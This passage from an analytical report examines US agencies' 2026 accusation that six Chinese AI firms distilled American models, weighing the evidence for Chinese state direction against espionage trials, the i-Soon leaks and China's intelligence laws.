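Directive 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence. One analyst might have an intercepted briefing to a vice-minister, of uncertain authenticity, while another has no intercepts but reasons that a government that watches its AI industry so closely must have noticed. Both might write "likely". A confidence level would help readers judge which kind of evidence is behind the agencies' sentence, but the agencies don't give one.

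SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) concludes that the agencies inferred that the Chinese government knew about the copying, but presented no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also stresses that the agencies claim awareness, not direction, and finds this caution striking in a document so specific about technique.

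CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further than the other reports, describing the copying as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by China's leaders. Neither of the agencies' two statements goes as far as alleging encouragement. CyberScoop does not present the phrase as a quotation, and the article contains other mistakes. It calls DeepSeek's V3 model "R3" and dates Kratsios's accusation about Kimi K3 to June, although Moonshot released K3 in July. The phrase is probably the reporter's own summary, though it agrees with the other reports that the agencies did not allege direction.

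#### Organised companies, and a military benefit

According to SecureWorld, the agencies also describe StepFun spreading its sessions across pools of employee accounts, and companies building central systems that choose a route to an American model and strip identifying data from each request. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the agencies as seeing "significant organizational investment" in these methods. This is further evidence against the small-team explanation, but it is not much evidence of state direction, because a company that serves millions of customers already knows how to build systems for routing requests.

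The companies also tried to save money. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers and compared the prices of different routes. This is only slight evidence against state funding, because a company working for a ministry on a fixed budget might economize just as one paying its own bills would.

When it announced the advisory, the NSA added that progress in Chinese AI models improves China's "military and cyberattack capabilities", according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. This explains why the copying worries American defence officials, but the PLA would benefit whether or not it had asked for the copying.

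### Models that did not yet exist

The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve came out. It later released updated versions of both, which could explain part of the discrepancy.

| American model on the list | Release | Earliest DeepSeek version it could plausibly have helped train |
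| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3 and R1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update of March 2025 or R1 update of May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2, September to December 2025 |
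| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The remaining two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI has not released models with exactly those names, though it sells GPT-4o mini and, since April 2025, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

If "R1 and V3" means the whole families, every model in the table could have contributed to some version. But the agencies also describe R1 as "released in early 2025", which refers to the original version. Later versions of DeepSeek's models also don't explain the collection dates. Nobody outside the American companies could have distilled GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025, because the public could not yet use them. Most likely, someone combined findings from different periods under one heading.

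The entries for other companies have similar problems. The agencies write that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the claim can only be true of a later version of M2. The models listed for Moonshot include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone build on it, so it is not clear that training on its outputs breaks any rule.

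The American labs' own records support the main accusation, and the agencies' list might contain correct findings under wrong dates. But these mistakes weaken the agencies' claim about the Chinese government. Errors on points that anyone can check give readers less reason to trust the agencies on a claim they can't document.

It is also unclear how much of the advisory is independent of the labs. SecureWorld says the agencies report that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, while Paganini attributes the switch to Moonshot. Anthropic reported in February that MiniMax had done this, so the detail probably came from Anthropic. If so, the advisory does not independently confirm it. Other details must have come from elsewhere. The agencies accuse StepFun, which Anthropic did not do in its September report, and they claim that Moonshot took significant data from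 Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which goes beyond what Anthropic published.

The agencies have not released the access logs behind their findings or a full set of totals for each company, as 三村 (2026) notes in *米政府、中国AI企業6社の「産業規模の蒸留」を名指し DeepSeek・Moonshot・Alibabaなど*, an article on a Japanese security site. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the claim about Fable 5 is based on OpenAI's or Anthropic's private data, a reseller's records or intelligence from China.

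### A Chinese company with government links

A month after the distillation advisory, the same three agencies and seven foreign partners published another, *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK, 2026). It concerns Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company that supplies hackers with tools and infrastructure. The agencies accuse the hackers of stealing emails and passwords from governments, hospitals, factories and other organisations, and they mention the Chinese government in quite different terms than in the distillation advisory.

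| | Distillation, 8 September 2026 | Integrity Technology, 8 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors | Three US agencies | Ten agencies from seven countries |
| Accused | Six AI companies | One company and the hackers it enables |
| Words about the state | "likely with Chinese government awareness" | "Chinese Government-linked" hackers; a company "with links to the Chinese government" |
| Doubt expressed | "Likely" | None |
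| Stated basis | None beside the statements about the government | Technical evidence from several FBI investigations |
| Detail that others can check | Target models, methods and warning signs | Almost 40 pages of technical traces that defenders can search for, with data files |

The October wording is firmer because a link between the government and the company implies contact, which awareness does not require. It still does not allege that the government gave an order. The agencies write that Integrity Technology "enables" the hackers, which does not establish who chose the victims.

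The published technical evidence is mostly about the hacking, too. A defender who finds one of the listed addresses in a company's network logs has reason to suspect Integrity Technology's customers, but the address doesn't identify a ministry. American officials have relied on other material to connect Integrity Technology to the government. In September 2024, then FBI director Christopher Wray said the company's chairman had publicly admitted to gathering intelligence for Chinese security agencies for years. The US Treasury sanctioned the company in January 2025. Nothing comparable is public about the six AI companies' distillation campaigns.

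American agencies have used stronger language where they thought they could identify the customer. In August 2025 the NSA and its partners published an advisory on "Chinese State-Sponsored Actors" that named companies providing cyber products and services to the MSS and the PLA. "Awareness" is a weaker term than either "state-sponsored" or "Government-linked". The same agencies work on all these documents and must know the difference, so they probably chose "awareness" because it matched what they could support.

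### What secrecy can explain

Defenders of the agencies can reply that spies must protect their sources, which is a good explanation for the missing evidence. To prove that a Chinese official knew about a distillation campaign, the NSA might have to publish an intercepted message, and the official would then change phones. An informant inside a ministry would face prison or worse if exposed. The FBI can publish evidence of hacking without much harm because it comes from victims' computers, but evidence that an official knew of a campaign is usually found only in China.

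The agencies could still have disclosed more without exposing sources. They could have stated their level of confidence, said whether they meant officials in Beijing or in a province, or described the general type of evidence. In an August 2026 advisory about hackers linked to China, the FBI wrote that its information came from "incident response and investigative techniques". That description is vague enough to protect sources, but readers can see from it that the claims rest on more than reasoning about how China works.

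Secrecy also can't easily explain why the agencies alleged only awareness, because agencies can assert that a government gave an order while keeping the proof secret. In January 2017, for example, US intelligence agencies published an assessment that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the American presidential election. They withheld their sources but stated how confident they were, including that the NSA was less confident than the CIA and FBI about one of the judgements. If the agencies had similar evidence that a Chinese ministry had directed the distillation, they could have made a similar allegation.

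The agencies may have avoided alleging state direction for diplomatic reasons. They published the advisory about two weeks before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, and the administration had already softened one measure against Chinese companies that summer to avoid a quarrel. But the FBI published its advisory on Chinese hackers in August, also before the meeting, and cabinet members had been threatening China with sanctions over distillation since July. An administration that wanted to justify sanctions had a reason to allege state direction if it could.

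The modest wording is therefore some evidence, though not strong, against state direction, or at least against Washington having good evidence of it. US intelligence agencies could miss a provincial bureau's arrangement with a single company, and they sometimes keep even their conclusions secret.

### Listings without a finding on direction

Suppliers need a licence to send controlled American technology to companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, the main American trade blacklist. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, Washington had not put any Chinese AI company on the list over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese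 Open-Weight Models*.

In November the department added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba to its export blacklist, together with six companies affiliated with Megaspeed, a data-centre firm. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes the listing to a risk that the companies would divert advanced AI chips to unauthorised users. The listing is therefore not an official verdict on Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba ran the largest distillation campaign.

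The new restrictions could still hurt the accused companies. Moonshot usually goes about six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The Commerce Department could add a company to its Entity List over distillation without showing that the Chinese government directed it. The department's rules require reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities threaten American national security or foreign policy interests, and a private company could meet that standard without ever having had contact with its government.

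### Beijing's denials

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations in general terms. After the White House memorandum in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", Collins reports. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

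Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and smears, and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) points out that Mao did not address the allegations against particular companies, the account of how they disguised their requests, or the shared subscriptions. Mao also did not mention the errors in the list of models, which would have been easy to criticize.

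Beijing's reported replies in September do not address the agencies' one claim about the Chinese government, that it probably knew about the companies' distillation. They neither deny that it knew nor announce that a regulator will look into the companies' conduct. Beijing has answered other charges more specifically. When several governments restricted DeepSeek's app in February 2025 over fears about users' data, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China had never asked any company or individual to collect or store data illegally, and never would. Guo was denying that the state had directed such conduct, and the reported September replies include no similar denial about distillation.

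Beijing's failure to say specifically that no agency asked for the copying is weak evidence either way. Spokespeople often reject an American accusation as a whole to avoid being drawn into its details, and a government that had ordered the copying would be as ready to deny it as one that had not. A specific denial would have been just as impossible to check.

The Commerce Ministry's replies are more informative than Mao's because they defend distillation itself. At least one part of the Chinese government had considered the practice and chosen to defend it publicly before the agencies published their advisory or soon after. The replies are better evidence of official awareness than anything the agencies have released, but they show only that the ministry knew of the technique and the accusations, not that it knew what Moonshot's engineers were doing.

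## Court cases and leaked files where state direction was tested

US security agencies can publish an accusation and keep the evidence secret, but prosecutors generally have to show theirs to a jury. Trials, along with internal files leaked from a Chinese hacking company, have produced detailed proof of state direction in aviation espionage and in hacking. The evidence of state direction in the best-documented AI case is much weaker.

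### An intelligence officer on trial

In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets from aviation companies. Xu's job at the ministry's branch in Jiangsu province was to obtain foreign aviation technology. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, according to the US Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*.

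*United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), the appeals court opinion upholding Xu's conviction, describes how he sought technology from foreign experts. Xu and his colleagues invited the experts to give talks in China and paid them for coming. Before a visit, Xu met Chinese specialists from state-owned aviation companies or a university in Nanjing and told them which technology he wanted. The specialists met the visitor, then judged how valuable the information was and what to ask for next.

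One target was David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer who specialised in composite fan blades. In 2017 he gave a talk in Nanjing, where he met Xu, who used a false name, and received $3,500. The FBI questioned Zheng that November and persuaded him to cooperate. At the FBI's direction, he offered Xu another meeting. Xu asked him to copy the files on his work computer onto a portable drive and then bring the computer to Europe.

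When Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, he was carrying blank memory cards and $7,000 in envelopes. Someone remotely wiped one of the four phones that agents took from Xu and a colleague, but the others held documents and messages about his intelligence work and his attempts to get foreign companies' secrets. Agents also found a photograph of a handwritten note with a diagram and detailed questions about GE's fan blades.

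Prosecutors could therefore name the official, his employer, the technology he wanted and the money he paid. Equivalent evidence of state-directed distillation would be messages in which an MSS officer asks a Moonshot engineer for Claude's answers on a particular subject, perhaps followed by a payment or a complaint about quality.

James Olson, a former head of counter-intelligence at the CIA, also told the jury how intelligence services recruit people and how Xu's behaviour fitted the pattern. This general knowledge helped the jury interpret Xu's messages, but it could not have replaced them as evidence. People in the public debate about distillation often have only general knowledge of this kind, without direct evidence like the messages.

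The FBI got much of its evidence because Xu needed an insider at GE, and the insider, David Zheng, lived in the United States and agreed to help the FBI. A company that distils Claude doesn't need an insider at Anthropic, so the FBI has no obvious equivalent source. The lack of a similar trial over distillation is therefore only weak evidence that no official directed it.

Xu received a sentence of 20 years. The United States sent him back to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

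### Hackers who look for a buyer afterwards

In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They included contracts, sales material and staff chats. Researchers at SentinelOne found that the company had earned about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. One chat shows that an employee hacked a university that was not on the target list, and that a supervisor dismissed it as an accident. If a government customer supplied the list, that would suggest state direction, but staff evidently did not always keep to it.

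American prosecutors announced charges in March 2025 against eight i-Soon employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security. The prosecutors said i-Soon billed China's two security ministries roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes a ministry had asked for the hack. In other cases i-Soon hacked on its own initiative, then sold or tried to sell the data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries. All ten defendants were at large when the charges were announced.

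i-Soon was not the only such business. The US Treasury has sanctioned Zhou Shuai's Shanghai Heiying, a private cybersecurity company that, it says, employed numerous hackers backed by China.

The degree of state direction could therefore vary from one i-Soon job to the next. A police bureau directs the hack when it orders the contents of a named person's inbox. If i-Soon steals emails first and then looks for a buyer, no bureau has chosen the victim, although bureaus that regularly buy such material encourage further theft. A payment record alone would not show whether a bureau had ordered the hack or bought the emails afterwards.

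An AI company could work the same way, copying a model first and offering the result to the PLA later. But i-Soon depended heavily on government customers, while an AI company can use Claude's answers in products it sells to anyone.

### Two offences that don't require an order

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal offences of trade secret theft, which differ mainly in who is meant to benefit.

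| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended beneficiary | A foreign government, a body it controls, or its agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any, including strategic or reputational | Economic |
| Must a state have ordered the theft? | No | No |
| Maximum prison term per count | 15 years | 10 years |
| Maximum fine per count for an individual | $5 million | $250,000 |

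An economic espionage conviction requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government took part or knew about it. An engineer who steals a turbine design, planning to give it to a state-owned power company in China, can be guilty even if the company has never heard of the plan. A conviction is therefore compatible with the second rung of the ladder, on which the state does not know.

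The case of Xiaoqing Zheng, another GE engineer, shows that conspiracy to commit economic espionage can involve little or no state direction. Zheng worked on seals for steam turbines and helped launch two turbine businesses in China. In July 2018 he hid 40 GE files inside a picture of a sunrise and emailed it to himself with the subject line "nice view", according to *United States v. Zheng* (Nardini, 2024), the opinion that upheld his conviction for that offence.

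Zheng's businesses had links to local government. He belonged to Thousand Talents, a state recruitment programme for experts abroad. In 2016 his nephew and business partner wrote to him that a provincial committee had approved an investment of 50 million, presumably yuan, and that the governor was coming to visit. The messages show that officials were encouraging the business, but not that they asked for GE's files or knew about them. Zheng argued on appeal that prosecutors had not tied his conduct to intelligence activity sponsored or coordinated by a foreign government. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GE Engineer’s Economic Espionage Conviction Withstands Appeal* (2024), the court replied that the law doesn't require this.

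Prosecutors have struggled even against companies with close ties to the state. In 2024 a judge acquitted the state-backed chipmaker Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage (Daily Journal, *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*, 2024). In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its charges against Pangang, a state-owned group, after 15 years (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*). State ownership can make it plausible that a company benefited from theft, but prosecutors still have to prove the theft and the intent.

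### The case of Linwei Ding

A US jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage over AI, the only such conviction publicly known, but a judge later overturned that part of the verdict. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading confidential material to a personal account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied text from Google's files into the notes program on his work laptop, then uploaded the notes as PDFs. This removed labels that Google's security software scanned for.

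Over about a year, Ding uploaded some 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors argued that 105 of them contained trade secrets covering the design of Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single supercomputer. The trade secrets concerned building and running the machines that train models, so the case is not about distillation or the theft of weights.

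The defence replied that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors had access to many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The defence also said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. In a long account of the trial, the business magazine The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone.

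#### Two start-ups

Ding had been looking for work in China since 2020 through a recruiter, who put him in touch with several companies. In June 2022 one of them, Rongshu, offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,800 at the time. Rongshu was a young Beijing company that worked on data security and had investment from Ant Group, the payments company.

Two months later Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, asked Ding whether he knew Google's internal document library and suggested that he tell Rongshu's engineers about it. Ding put this off until his return. He added that the documents were confidential, but that what he knew would not be confidential after he left the job. In The Wire China's account, Yuan's message is the closest anyone in China comes to asking for Google's secrets, and Yuan was a private businessman.

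Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and started his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for linking large numbers of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, agreed to invest in return for 7 per cent of the company. Ding told investors that Zhisuan only needed to copy Google's system, improve it and adapt it to Chinese conditions. He still worked for Google, and had asked an intern to swipe his badge at the office while he was in China.

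Google questioned Linwei Ding in early December 2023 about some new uploads, and he said he had no plans to leave the company. Later that month, Google learned of his presentation to investors in Beijing. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly there on a one-way ticket.

#### His contacts with the Chinese state

Ding looked for government customers and money in the autumn of 2023. He told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan and provide computing power if MiraclePlus took part. He met officials who ran a high-tech zone in Chongqing, and Zhisuan signed a cooperation agreement with a university institute in Sichuan. Zhisuan's list of prospective customers included the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon and a think tank belonging to the industry ministry.

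Around the beginning of December, he also applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's Xuhui district. Such programmes offer money and facilities to people who bring expertise from abroad. Ding wrote that he would help China reach an international standard in computing infrastructure. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives this application considerable weight.

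A talent programme that pays people to bring home what they know can encourage theft, because applicants may not separate their own skills from their employer's secrets. But Ding applied more than 18 months after he began uploading Google's files, so this application can't have prompted him to start, though he could have known earlier that such programmes existed. The evidence of state direction would be stronger if an official had invited him to apply in 2022 and asked what he could bring.

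#### A verdict half undone

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Chhabria refused because the law requires neither a state sponsor nor proof that Ding handed the secrets over. Zhisuan's plans to serve public bodies were enough for the charges to go to trial. But Chhabria called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government rather than himself.

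The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. Roman Rozhavsky, a senior FBI counter-intelligence official, said Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government". His statement suggests that Ding acted as an agent of the state, but prosecutors did not have to prove that to convict him of espionage, and the reported evidence did not show it.

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that Chhabria refused a new trial in June but postponed his decision on whether prosecutors had proved intent to benefit the Chinese government. Intent was in doubt because prosecutors had told the jury that the thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with state bodies came from autumn 2023. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets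 case*, they argued that Ding could have planned to work with the state from the beginning, and that he continued the same crime when he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. Chhabria doubted that a reasonable jury could infer the earlier intent, and he said prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

On 20 August, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties. The evidence, he wrote, suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". He also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal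 After IP Theft Trial*.

Prosecutors failed to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Some reports overstate what they failed to prove. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, for example, says they never proved that Ding was working for China, a much stronger claim that they did not have to prove.

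On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the Justice Department is appealing against the espionage ruling and Ding is appealing against his theft conviction. Even if the department wins, the result will not be a finding that Beijing directed him.

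The State Department imposed sanctions in October on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in or benefiting from the theft of trade secrets, which would not require any government involvement. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

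Ding's case is informative because investigators searched his home, devices and accounts, and the jury read private messages in which he discussed his plans. The FBI had similar access to Xu's phones and found evidence of his work as an intelligence officer, whereas Ding's messages showed him trying to raise money. This is fairly good evidence that no agency was directing Ding, but it can't be extended to DeepSeek or Alibaba, because no American court has seen their internal messages.

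### Spies and AI labs

As of early December 2026, prosecutors do not appear to have publicly accused Chinese intelligence officers of trying to steal a leading AI lab's weights or recruit its staff. A few reports come closer than Ding's case. OpenAI said in October 2024 that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent its employees emails with malicious attachments. The attempt failed, and OpenAI did not say the group worked for a government or was after weights. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives believed the 2023 intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

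Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that he was sure people were trying to steal AI labs' most valuable technical secrets, and that they might be succeeding. He gave no example. His suspicion is reasonable, since an intelligence service that spent years pursuing jet engine fan blades would probably want AI models too, but his statement is not evidence of a particular operation.

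The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no such operation took place in the past two years. Prosecutors said Xu's conspiracy began in 2013, and police did not arrest him until 2018. A similar operation that began against an AI lab in 2024 could easily still be secret. A lab that discovered one might also keep quiet, at the FBI's request or to protect its reputation.

Even proof that an intelligence service tried to steal a model's weights would not show who directed the distillation campaigns. The service might have tried because it did not control the companies copying the model's answers, or because it thought the answers were not enough.

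### How often a state employee is involved

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has collected 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage in the United States since 2000. Chinese government or military employees were directly involved in 49 per cent, private Chinese citizens in 41 per cent, and non-Chinese people, mostly Americans recruited by Chinese officials, in the remaining 10 per cent.

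CSIS started with cases already identified as espionage, while most distillation begins with a company buying access to a model. The 49 per cent figure is therefore not the chance that a state agency directed the distillation. The survey also leaves out more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits by American companies against Chinese entities. Many of those disputes are probably commercial, so including them would likely lower the state's share.

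Other gaps in the survey could push the figure in the opposite direction. Skilled spies are less likely to be caught than a clumsy engineer, and CSIS can't count undiscovered operations. The survey also categorizes cases by who took part, who may not be the people who gave the orders. An i-Soon employee, for example, is a private citizen even when working through a ministry's target list. The survey does show that both state employees and private citizens have often stolen American technology, so both explanations of the distillation campaigns are plausible.

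Prosecutors' choices also affect which cases become public. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme to counter economic espionage and other threats from China. It included strong cases such as Xu's, but also many charges against academics that had little to do with spying. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

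Prosecutors charged Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, with wire fraud and false statements in connection with NASA research grants, not with passing secrets to China. He faced up to 20 years in prison, but a judge acquitted him of all charges in September 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *Engineering Professor Acquitted in Latest Setback to DOJ’s “China Initiative”* (2021). In cases like this, prosecutors treated a connection to a Chinese institution as a security concern without showing that the institution had asked for anything.

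The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. Matthew Olsen, who announced the decision, said that grouping the cases under one name had contributed to a perception that the department applied a lower standard to conduct involving China. Chhabria raised a similar doubt about Ding's prosecution in April 2025, saying he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

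## What Chinese law requires of companies

Many American accounts of Chinese companies start from the general rule that Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services, and treat an order to a particular company as hardly worth looking for. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, makes the strongest version of this argument. It says the Communist Party announced in 2017 that it would compel citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world.

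The statutes give Chinese agencies wide powers, but differ in which agencies can make requests, what they can request and what happens to a company that refuses.

### The National Intelligence Law

China's legislature passed the National Intelligence Law in June 2017 and amended it in 2018. Article 5 gives the law's powers to the state security agencies, police intelligence and military intelligence. The industry ministry and the internet regulator are not on that list, so this law would not oblige a company to copy a model at the request of either.

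Most of the controversy concerns Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017). It requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Under Article 29, anyone who leaks such secrets can be detained for 15 days, or prosecuted if the leak is a crime. A company that received a secret request to distil Claude could not lawfully announce it, so the silence of Chinese companies is not evidence that they received no such requests.

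Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations, but gives companies no procedure for enforcing this. Article 10 lets the agencies use necessary methods at home and abroad. It covers the agencies' own operations and affects companies only in combination with Article 14, which lets agencies ask organisations and citizens for necessary help. The verb in Article 14, *yaoqiu*, can mean anything from "request" to "demand". *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner 2017) translates it as "demand", while *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, a paper published by Canada's intelligence service, uses "request".

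Article 12 gets less attention, although it fits distillation better. It lets the agencies form cooperative relationships with companies and entrust work to them. If a provincial state security bureau wanted to copy Claude's skill at finding software flaws, it could commission Moonshot to collect Claude's answers under Article 12, or call on the company for help under Article 14. The bureau could also wait until Moonshot had collected the answers for the company's own reasons, then ask to see the files under Article 16. The first two would be state direction, while the third would only show that the bureau was interested in what the company already had.

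Article 28 penalizes individuals for obstructing intelligence work, but the law sets no fine for companies. An agency can recommend that an employer discipline the person responsible, and the police or state security can issue a warning or detain the person for up to 15 days. If the obstruction is a crime, prosecutors can bring charges. The law also provides rewards for significant contributions and compensation for losses, so an agency can offer a company incentives as well as make threats.

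Companies may complain about agencies that exceed their powers, and Article 31 provides for punishing officials who leak trade secrets. Tanner points out that companies may have to complain to the same agency that made the demand, and that the law has no procedure for suspending an improper demand during a review. He contrasts this with the United States, where companies have sued over intelligence requests and the accompanying gag orders.

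### The same duty in other laws

Several other statutes contain similar duties. The table covers the main ones, together with the rules for generative AI.

| Law | Who may ask | For what | Penalty for refusing | Way to object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Intelligence Law, 2017 | State security, police and military intelligence | Necessary help with intelligence work | For obstruction: a warning, up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution | Complaint |
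| National Security Law, 2015 | State security, police and military bodies | Necessary support and assistance | None of its own; other laws apply | Complaint |
| Counter-Espionage Law, revised 2023 | Mainly state security | Evidence and data in spying investigations | For obstruction: a warning or up to 10 days' detention, and up to 30,000 yuan; for withholding data, the Data Security Law's fines | Administrative review of a penalty, then court |
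| Cybersecurity Law, amended 2025 | Police and state security | Technical support in protecting national security and investigating crime | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for a company that still refuses or in a serious case | Administrative review of a penalty, or court |
| Data Security Law, 2021 | Police and state security | Data needed for the same purposes | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | Administrative review of a penalty, or court |
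| Generative AI measures, 2023 | The internet regulator and other ministries | An account of training data and algorithms, with technical help | Penalties under other laws; otherwise a warning, then suspension of the service | Administrative review of a penalty, or court |

The right to go to court is narrower than it looks in the table. A company can challenge a fine after an agency imposes it, but Chinese courts do not hear suits against acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. None of these laws lets a company have a judge examine a secret request before complying.

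Of these laws, the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015, translated by DigiChina) states the duty most generally. *Safeguarding Our Future*, a 2023 bulletin from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, summarises it as a duty to assist the government and intelligence services "when ordered". On that reading, the law alone doesn't show whether anyone has ordered a company to distil American models.

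The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, a term broad enough to include any company that runs an online AI service, to give police and state security technical support. The fines for refusing are too small to deter a company the size of Alibaba. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000), and responsible managers up to 100,000 yuan each, according to the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2025). In October 2025, legislators raised the top fine for the worst security failures to 10 million yuan but left the fine for refusing to assist unchanged from the 2016 text (in English in DigiChina's *Translation*, 2018).

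The 2025 amendments also added a passage on AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting research on algorithms and the building of "training data resources" and computing power, according to the translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The article does not mention foreign models. An official could cite it when funding a dataset of either licensed Chinese textbooks or Claude's answers.

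The Counter-Espionage Law mostly concerns information leaving China. *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide for foreign companies by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, reports that the 2023 revision extended the law beyond state secrets to other documents and data "of concern to national security". The cases in the guide fit the law's focus on information leaving China. State security officers took action against Capvision, a consultancy that gathered information on sensitive Chinese industries for clients, some of whom had close ties to foreign governments and intelligence agencies. A court in Hefei sentenced a seed company's former manager to 18 months in prison for selling parent rice seeds to a foreign buyer.

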